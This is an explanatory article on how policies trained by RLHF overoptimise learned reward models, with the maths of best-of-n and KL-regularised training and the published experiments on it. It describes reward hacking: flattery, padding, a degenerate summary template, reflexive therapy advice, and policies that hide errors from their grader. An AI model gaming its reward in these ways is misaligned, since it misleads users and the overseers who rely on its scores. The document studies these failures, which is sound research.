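# Overoptimisation of learned reward models and the direction of the errors it produces

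## How a reward model is trained, optimised and exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Human raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and expresses this prediction as a single score. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers use RLHF for tasks such as summarising, where people can recognise a better answer but can't write a formula for one. The reward model stands in for the raters because having people score every answer produced in training would be too slow and expensive.

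A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and heavy optimisation exploits its errors. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while the true quality of the answers falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in experiments at OpenAI that used human judges. Light optimisation improved the model's summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the score was negatively correlated with human preferences.

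When overoptimisation makes a policy's answers worse, the way they get worse depends on the kind of error in the reward model. If the errors are scattered, the policy drifts towards answers that have little in common except that the reward model scored them too high. But if the reward model consistently overrates flattery, the policy produces more flattery.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They then gathered summaries from several sources and asked hired labellers to pick the better one in each pair. The dataset they released holds 64,832 of these comparisons. To build the reward model, they copied the fine-tuned language model and added a layer that outputs one number. They then trained the language model with reinforcement learning, using that number as the reward.

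The policy is the model being optimised. For each prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible answers $y$. The base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is the same model before this optimisation starts.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

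$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when the rejected answer does.

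Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that optimisation ideally produces. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and rewards can safely be compared only between answers to the same prompt.

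The formula also treats disagreement among raters as noise around one stable preference. If 73% of raters choose one answer over another, its fitted score is one point higher, whether the other 27% were careless or wanted something different.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simpler method is best-of-$n$. The policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. The policy's weights don't change, but the procedure as a whole behaves like a new policy that gives high-scoring answers more often than the base policy does.

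KL divergence measures how far a new policy has moved. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a well-known formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The expression above can be derived from the answers' ranks. Let $u$ be the share of base-policy answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single random draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ draws all have to fall below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the expression. The divergence is $2.773 - 0.9375$, or about 1.84 nats, for $n = 16$ and about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$, so it grows slowly compared with the number of answers drawn.

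Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, such as yes and no. At most, best-of-n can switch entirely to the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. The formula is a good approximation for paragraph-length answers, when each possible answer is very unlikely. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.0005 nats for $n = 16$ and $\delta$ of one in a million.

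The other method changes the network itself. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, and a penalty holds the policy near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \frac{1}{t}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts. (Most papers write $\beta$ for $1/t$, though some write $\beta$ for $t$ itself.) If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

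$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)},$$

where $Z_t(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reason is short. The objective equals a constant minus $1/t$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_t$, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two coincide.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The base policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and B scores one point higher. The share of B rises to 23% at $t = 1$, 69% at $t = 3$ and 94% at $t = 5$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They also explain that without the penalty, the policy would put all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, even if the reward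 were a perfect measure of quality. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those on which they trained the reward model.

Real training only approximates the ideal solution, but the formula shows what the two methods have in common. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, both reweight the base policy's own answers towards higher reward. Best-of-n weights an answer by its rank, and KL-regularised training weights it by the exponential of its score, so a few extreme scores can matter much more in KL-regularised training. With either method, a feature of answers becomes more common only if it is over-represented among the answers that receive the most weight.

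### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His remark is better known in a later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score is literally a target, because the policy is trained to increase it.

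Goodhart's law describes an outcome without specifying its cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. All four can occur when a reward model scores answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes what most of them would look like in that setting.

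Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the score is true quality plus an unrelated error, the answer with the top score will tend to be a good one that also got lucky. Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect for normally distributed quality $X$ and independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. When both have mean zero, an answer with score $\hat{x}$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

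When scores contain as much noise as signal, an answer that scores 2 has a true quality of 1 on average. This overestimation is unavoidable because no score is exact, but it is mild. Expected quality still rises with the score, so picking the top-scoring answer remains the right choice.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces answers outside the range of the training data. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, because none of the answers was very long. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the training data. At those lengths, extra length no longer improves the answer, but the score keeps rising.

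Length can also be exploited through a different fault, causal Goodhart. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality without causing it. A policy that pads its answers raises its score without adding information. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, this problem disappears when one only samples and selects, without intervening on the proxy. Best-of-n should therefore suffer less from it than reinforcement learning. It selects from answers the base policy would have written anyway, and the longer ones are still more informative, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights and can teach it to pad.

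Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals that knowingly games the measure. In answer scoring, such a policy would work out how its grader operates and, for instance, hide an error because the grader only deducts for errors it detects. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. By 2026 the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues, treated manipulation of the grader as an established category, with concealed errors among its typical patterns. The label is easy to overuse, since a policy can pad or flatter because those answers earned reward, without having any model of its grader.

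### Two gaps between the score and what raters want

Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap", the difference between the objective that developers have in mind and the reward they train on. For the present question it helps to split that difference in two. Write $r$ for the reward model's score, $\ell$ for the score that would best describe the labels raters actually gave, and $r^*$ for the score that would describe rater intent, meaning what the raters would want if they had full information. Then

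$$r - r^* = (r - \ell) + (\ell - r^*).$$

The term $r - \ell$ is the gap between the reward model and the labels. The reward model has limited capacity and is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so it predicts some preferences wrongly. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on artificial summaries, and one test compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The repetition adds nothing for a reader, but the model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the single title higher in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the model with 1.3 billion.

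In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert draws on a 2023 talk by John Schulman to separate three sources of error. The reward model may be unable to represent the preferences (approximation error), it may overfit the comparisons it was trained on (estimation error), and the policy may train too hard against the reward model (optimisation error). Lambert also warns against confusing overoptimisation with overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy can still earn high reward on prompts it has never seen, even though the reward no longer tracks what users want.

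The term $\ell - r^*$ is the gap between the labels and rater intent. Raters work quickly, miss mistakes, and may like an answer for reasons they would reject on reflection. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in an earlier summarisation project liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and so liked the trained model's output, which the researchers thought fairly poor. For their own project they trained the labellers in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. Korbak and colleagues cite a lower figure, 63%, for agreement between annotators and researchers in a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, where chance agreement would be 50%.

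More comparisons and larger networks slowly narrow the gap between reward model and labels. In the summarisation project, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Neither narrows the gap between labels and intent. If raters make a consistent mistake, a better reward model will reproduce it more faithfully. Experiments that use a second reward model instead of people to supply the labels, as Gao and colleagues do, can measure only the gap between reward model and labels, a limitation they state themselves.

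### Random, systematic and shared error

Within either gap the errors can have different structures, and the structure decides what happens to behaviour.

A reward model's error is random if, after accounting for an answer's true quality, the error is unrelated to any describable feature of the answer, such as length, tone or agreement with the user. The scores do not vary by chance, because the model is a fixed function of the text.

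Systematic error depends on such a feature, so a policy can learn to produce the feature. Many examples have been documented, including overconfidence, agreement with the user, an answer's position in the comparison, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026).

An error is shared if separately trained reward models make it in the same direction. A systematic error is not necessarily shared. For example, one reward model might consistently overrate bullet points because of an accident in its own training, while others do not.

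A small calculation shows why it matters whether a reward model's errors are random or systematic. Suppose sixteen answers are equally good, and the reward model adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to their scores. The answer chosen by best-of-16 will score about 1.77 above the average but be no better than the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects any selection on a noisy score. Now suppose that four of the sixteen answers open by complimenting the user. If the noise is unrelated to compliments, the chosen answer has a 25% chance of opening with one, the same as before selection, so the score overstates quality but behaviour doesn't change.

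If the reward model adds one extra point for a compliment, the probability rises to about 67%. KL-regularised training has the same effect in a simpler form. If a feature earns a bonus of $b$ and the rewards otherwise have the same distribution with and without it, training at strength $t$ multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{tb}$. A modest bonus therefore makes the feature appear in most responses once $t$ is large enough, while a bonus of zero leaves the odds unchanged.

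Random error still makes optimisation less efficient. The reward is quality plus error, so the exponential formula weights each answer by $e^{t \cdot \text{quality}}$ times $e^{t \cdot \text{error}}$. When the error is independent of everything else, the second factor averages out across answers of any given quality, so the policy ends up with the same mix of good and bad answers as under a noiseless reward at the same $t$. But it has moved further from the base policy, because it also favours answers that the reward overrates by chance.

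This reasoning assumes that very large errors are rare enough for the average to exist, which can be false. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. Normally distributed discrepancies do little harm. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, then among the very highest scores, higher scores go with worse outcomes. Falling quality therefore does not prove systematic error, since rare, enormous random errors could also cause it. Such errors could not, however, cause a consistent bias towards longer or more flattering answers.

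Averaging several reward models is the natural test for shared error. If each model's error is a common part $s$ plus an independent part, averaging $k$ models leaves $s$ unchanged and divides the variance of the independent part by $k$. The common part can come from anything the models share, and the labels are an obvious candidate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that raters' independent lapses around a stable preference average out as the data grow, but a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation and enters the reward model, even when the raters never influence one another. The paper hypothesises that strain under harsh working conditions causes such a shift, and proposes auditing for it but does not measure it. The same statistics apply to any leaning that most raters share. Checking raters against one another, the usual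 form of quality control, would not expose such a leaning because they agree on that point.

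## An experiment in which one reward model stands in for human raters

Measuring overoptimisation requires scoring the same answers twice, once with the reward that the policy trains on and once with a measure not used in training. Human judgement is the obvious choice for the second score, but collecting enough of it to draw a smooth curve is slow and expensive. Much of what researchers know about how the second score declines therefore comes from experiments in which another reward model replaces human raters.

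### Human judges and split data

Stiennon and colleagues ran the experiment with paid human labellers. They trained several policies against one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL penalty, and asked the labellers to compare the resulting summaries with those that the Reddit posters had written themselves. The labellers' judgements showed that light optimisation improved the summaries but heavy optimisation made them worse. The two policies chosen for the rest of the project had moved 14 and 18 nats from the base policy, while one of the overoptimised policies had moved about 250.

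The summaries from that last policy still conveyed the gist of each post, but they all followed one strange template. Somebody "stubbornly postponees" something despite a reasonable compromise offer, this has bad effects in two areas of life, and the writer begs for help, misspelt as "halp". The policy used the template for posts about a gymnastics hobby, a landlord's broken fridge and a roommate's rent. This repetition looks like systematic error. It is hard to imagine labellers liking the style, so the reward model presumably scored it higher than they would have. We can't tell from the samples whether a separately trained reward model would also have overrated the template.

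The project also gave an early sign that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point in KL divergence.

A fall in agreement between a reward model and human raters can overstate how much worse the model's judgements have become. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with raters on 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from a policy that had only imitated human summaries, and on 62.3% of comparisons between summaries from the optimised policy. The raters' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so part of the reward model's drop probably occurred because the optimised summaries were harder to tell apart.

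A cheaper check uses held-out data, as with a test set. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a reward model to each. They trained policies against the first model and used the second only for measurement. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's score rose above the second's. Across seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were more robust to overoptimisation than smaller ones.

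Bai and colleagues warn that this test is not conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. A shared error cancels out of the difference between their scores, so a policy could exploit it heavily without the scores diverging. Shared errors were likely, since both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers and both models had gone through the same earlier training. The gap between the two curves therefore probably understates the overoptimisation.

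Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from different points in training and converted their choices to Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. The reward model had predicted much larger gains than these ratings showed. A significant part of the gap came from a difference in the conversations rather than from exploited errors. In the human test, the competing models wrote every reply, whereas in training the policy wrote only the last reply to a dialogue that other models had produced.

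At an earlier stage of the same project, many policies erred in a clear direction, giving the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data on harmful requests. They had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained many examples of replies to avoid and almost no skilful ones. A bland deflection was enough for a very high harmlessness score. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

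### A gold reward model and its imitators

Both projects measured the decline at only a few points, or with a second score that might share the first one's errors. Gao and colleagues wanted enough points to fit a formula, so they replaced the human raters with one large reward model and treated its scores as correct. Its score is the gold reward, and the score of the model that the policy optimises against is the proxy reward.

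The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a project in which OpenAI trained language models to follow instructions. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts, and the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair counted as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They had also tried two smaller models, but these predicted preferences barely better than chance.

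The labels contained no noise, because the gold model always picked the answer it scored higher. Any difference between gold and proxy therefore came from the proxy's limited size, its limited data or the way it generalised.

The researchers optimised the policy against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation over the base policy's average.

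### Two laws and where they peak

The formulas measure distance from the base policy as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Bai and colleagues had noticed that reward rises roughly linearly with $d$. They argued that, for a small change to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Reward grows in proportion to the change, because nobody has yet optimised the starting policy for reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. Reward should then grow with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence.

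The gold reward starts out this way and then bends. Gao and colleagues found that these two laws describe it well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both laws, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it later declines.

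The researchers found the formulas empirically, by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted. The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n law, because they chose it after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. When they then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, the new points fell close to the predicted curve. The law for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite, but the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. The proxy reward was harder to model than the gold reward, and the paper gives no satisfactory formula for it.

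Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these distances into the laws gives the gold reward at each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
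| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(One figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. It falls beyond that point, and at $d = 4$, or 16 nats, the selected answers are no better than a random one. Reaching 16 nats would take about 24 million answers per prompt, so best-of-n is in practice a fairly safe way to optimise.

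With $\alpha = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.2$, again chosen only for illustration, the gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.15, where $d = e^{1.75} \approx 5.75$, or 33 nats. It returns to its starting value at about 245 nats. Training can move the policy this far because each step starts from the policy the last step produced.

The reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients. If $\beta$ were a quarter smaller, the best-of-n peak would move from 4 nats to 7, but the reinforcement learning peak would move from 33 nats to 207. A small error in the fitted ratio $\alpha/\beta$ therefore greatly changes the predicted stopping point for reinforcement learning.

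In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n did for the same improvement or decline. The two methods look much more alike when one plots gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. On that plot, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reaches a somewhat higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimise. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward, which increases KL divergence without optimising anything, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

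The fall after the peak also gives some evidence about the kind of error, since normally distributed noise would slow the rise in gold reward but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues accordingly attribute the shortfall in the initial slope, which $\alpha$ captures, to regressional Goodhart, and expect the $\beta$ term to come mostly from extremal Goodhart. This is plausible, but the curves alone don't establish it, because heavy-tailed random error could also make gold reward fall.

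### What moves the peak

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxies did better, and both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fit all proxy sizes, and only $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew. Gold reward therefore started out much the same with a larger proxy but peaked later and higher. Because the trend was smooth, the researchers could predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

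More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a clearly better result. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

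Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation in this experiment. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion, and so had less to gain, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, so the more capable policy did not appear to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. This suggests that the reward model, more than the policy, determines when overoptimisation sets in, but the evidence is thin because the researchers compared only two policy sizes.

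The result on the KL penalty has the most direct bearing on practice, since the penalty is the standard safeguard. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and plotted the gold reward against each policy's distance from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would, but it did not change the gold reward at any given distance. It did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold without improving the answers. For this reason the researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

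If that holds generally, adjusting the penalty can only move the policy along the curve, not raise the curve itself, and choosing a good point requires knowing where the gold reward peaks. There are two reasons for caution. Gao and colleagues saw signs that the result depends on training settings, and PPO's built-in restraint, which keeps each new policy close to a recent one, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why. Other projects have used the explicit penalty very lightly. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, so that even 100 nats reduced the reward by only 0.1 points, and said the penalty might be unnecessary.

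### Repeated rounds of feedback

An alternative to stopping is to collect new labels. After some optimisation, raters compare answers from the current policy, a new reward model is trained on the enlarged dataset, and optimisation resumes. The new comparisons cover the kind of answers the policy now gives, which were rare in the old reward model's training data.

The law for reinforcement learning yields a prediction for this procedure. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, that distances add up across rounds, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time. Each round then contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the sum is

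$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Compared with a single round, $k$ rounds raise the gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. With the illustrative coefficients above and $d = 5.75$, four rounds would raise it from 1.15 to about 2.75. The term with $\alpha$ doesn't change, so on this account fresh data reduces the damage from leaving the training range but not the effect of ordinary noise.

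The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. With $k$ rounds, its peak is $k$ times as high as with one round and occurs at $k$ times the value of $d$, so the predicted improvement would keep growing as rounds were added. Gao and colleagues accept that the prediction must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they did not test it.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues supports the general direction. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from their base dataset. They trained a second on the same number, but took a third from the base dataset, a third from answers that an early reward model had selected by best-of-n, and a third from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and because the amount of data was the same, the advantage came from which answers the raters had compared. The experiment did not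 vary the number of rounds, so it can't confirm the $\log k$. New labels also reflect the raters' existing habits, so repeated rounds don't change the gap between labels and intent.

### Policies that serve as their own reward model

Many developers have since dropped the separate reward model. Their methods start from the formula for the ideal policy in KL-regularised training. Solved for the reward, it reads

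$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{t} \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{t}\log Z_t(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) therefore inserts the first term into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy then defines an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the policy is than the base policy to give an answer.

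Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation persists when the proxy is removed. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven penalty strengths for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

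For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model reached high divergences and overoptimised almost at once. The largest overoptimised less, and under IPO its win rate showed little or no decline. Policy size had a weak effect when the reward model was separate, but the two findings may be compatible because in these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that reward model size had a large effect.

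The older law for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, still fit surprisingly well when GPT-4's win rate replaced the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a curve quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fit about equally well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't show whether the formula should include the logarithm.

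Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between A and B, with each winning once. If the base policy gives A and B equally often, the loss requires only that the new policy does so too, so the loss is the same whether the new policy gives each half the time or puts nearly all its probability on C, which no rater has seen. Real data cover a tiny share of the possible answers, so the loss allows many such solutions. When the researchers trained a small network on a toy problem with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

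On this account, the comparisons alone don't determine which responses gain probability, so something else must determine the direction of the drift. The researchers hypothesise that models with little capacity, or those kept close to their starting point, extrapolate along simple features such as length.

The implicit reward's accuracy on recorded preferences, which is the usual check on a reward model, was also of little help. Under DPO and SLiC, it had almost no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. Under IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both.

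### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. A paper from September 2026 proposes one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much gold reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if it may move at most $K$ nats from the base policy. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly as

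$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, increasing the budget extracts nothing more from the data and only adds room to exploit the proxy's errors.

The derivation treats possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$. For any policy, however cleverly it uses the comparisons, the expected gain $\Delta$ over the base policy then satisfies

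$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ holds because shifting the mean of a normal distribution by $\delta$ uses $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so $K$ nats allow a shift of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about any others. The policy can at most find the best suitable answer among those compared, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the bound by comparing every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which gives nearly the full ranking of that set even when the labels are noisy. For large budgets, this case is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound.

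The rule implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama, supplied the gold reward in place of human raters. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on its labels. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, made 300 pairs of answers for each, and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$.

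For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in that peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The difference between the two logarithmic fits was not statistically significant, although the test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger proxies with clean labels. The safe conclusion is that the gain grows with some slow function of the logarithm of the dataset size. Much of the support for the square root comes from the theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards. That assumption was only approximately true, since the gold rewards were skewed towards low values on all four prompts that the researchers examined.

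They then made the labels noisy by drawing each one at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, instead of always preferring the answer with the higher gold reward. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The growth was still logarithmic, with slightly looser fits of about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ now fit marginally better.

The trend's survival after a third of the labels were reversed does not show that rater error hardly matters, because the reversals were independent of one another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they are also most common when two answers are nearly equal in quality. Such errors average out as the data grow, but a bias shared by most raters would not.

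The law also applies more narrowly in some ways than its form suggests. Aouad and colleagues imitated KL-regularised training by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy reward, without ever training a policy. This gave results very similar to best-of-n. They also used the gold reward to locate each peak, which a developer with only a proxy can't do. The theory limits the gain but doesn't explain the decline. Its proof uses a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the comparisons. On average, optimising against such a proxy yields exactly the gold reward it predicts, so there is no overoptimisation. Overoptimisation occurs with real proxies because training doesn't produce that ideal estimate.

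### What the curves leave out

All these laws describe only the average quality of a policy's answers. Two policies could sit at the same point on the same curve, one because it pads its answers and the other because it invents facts, and fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can't distinguish them. People found the template in the overoptimised Reddit summaries by reading them, and nobody could derive the reflexive advice to seek therapy from the coefficients. To learn which behaviour increases, one has to choose a feature, count how often it appears and check whether it raises the reward.

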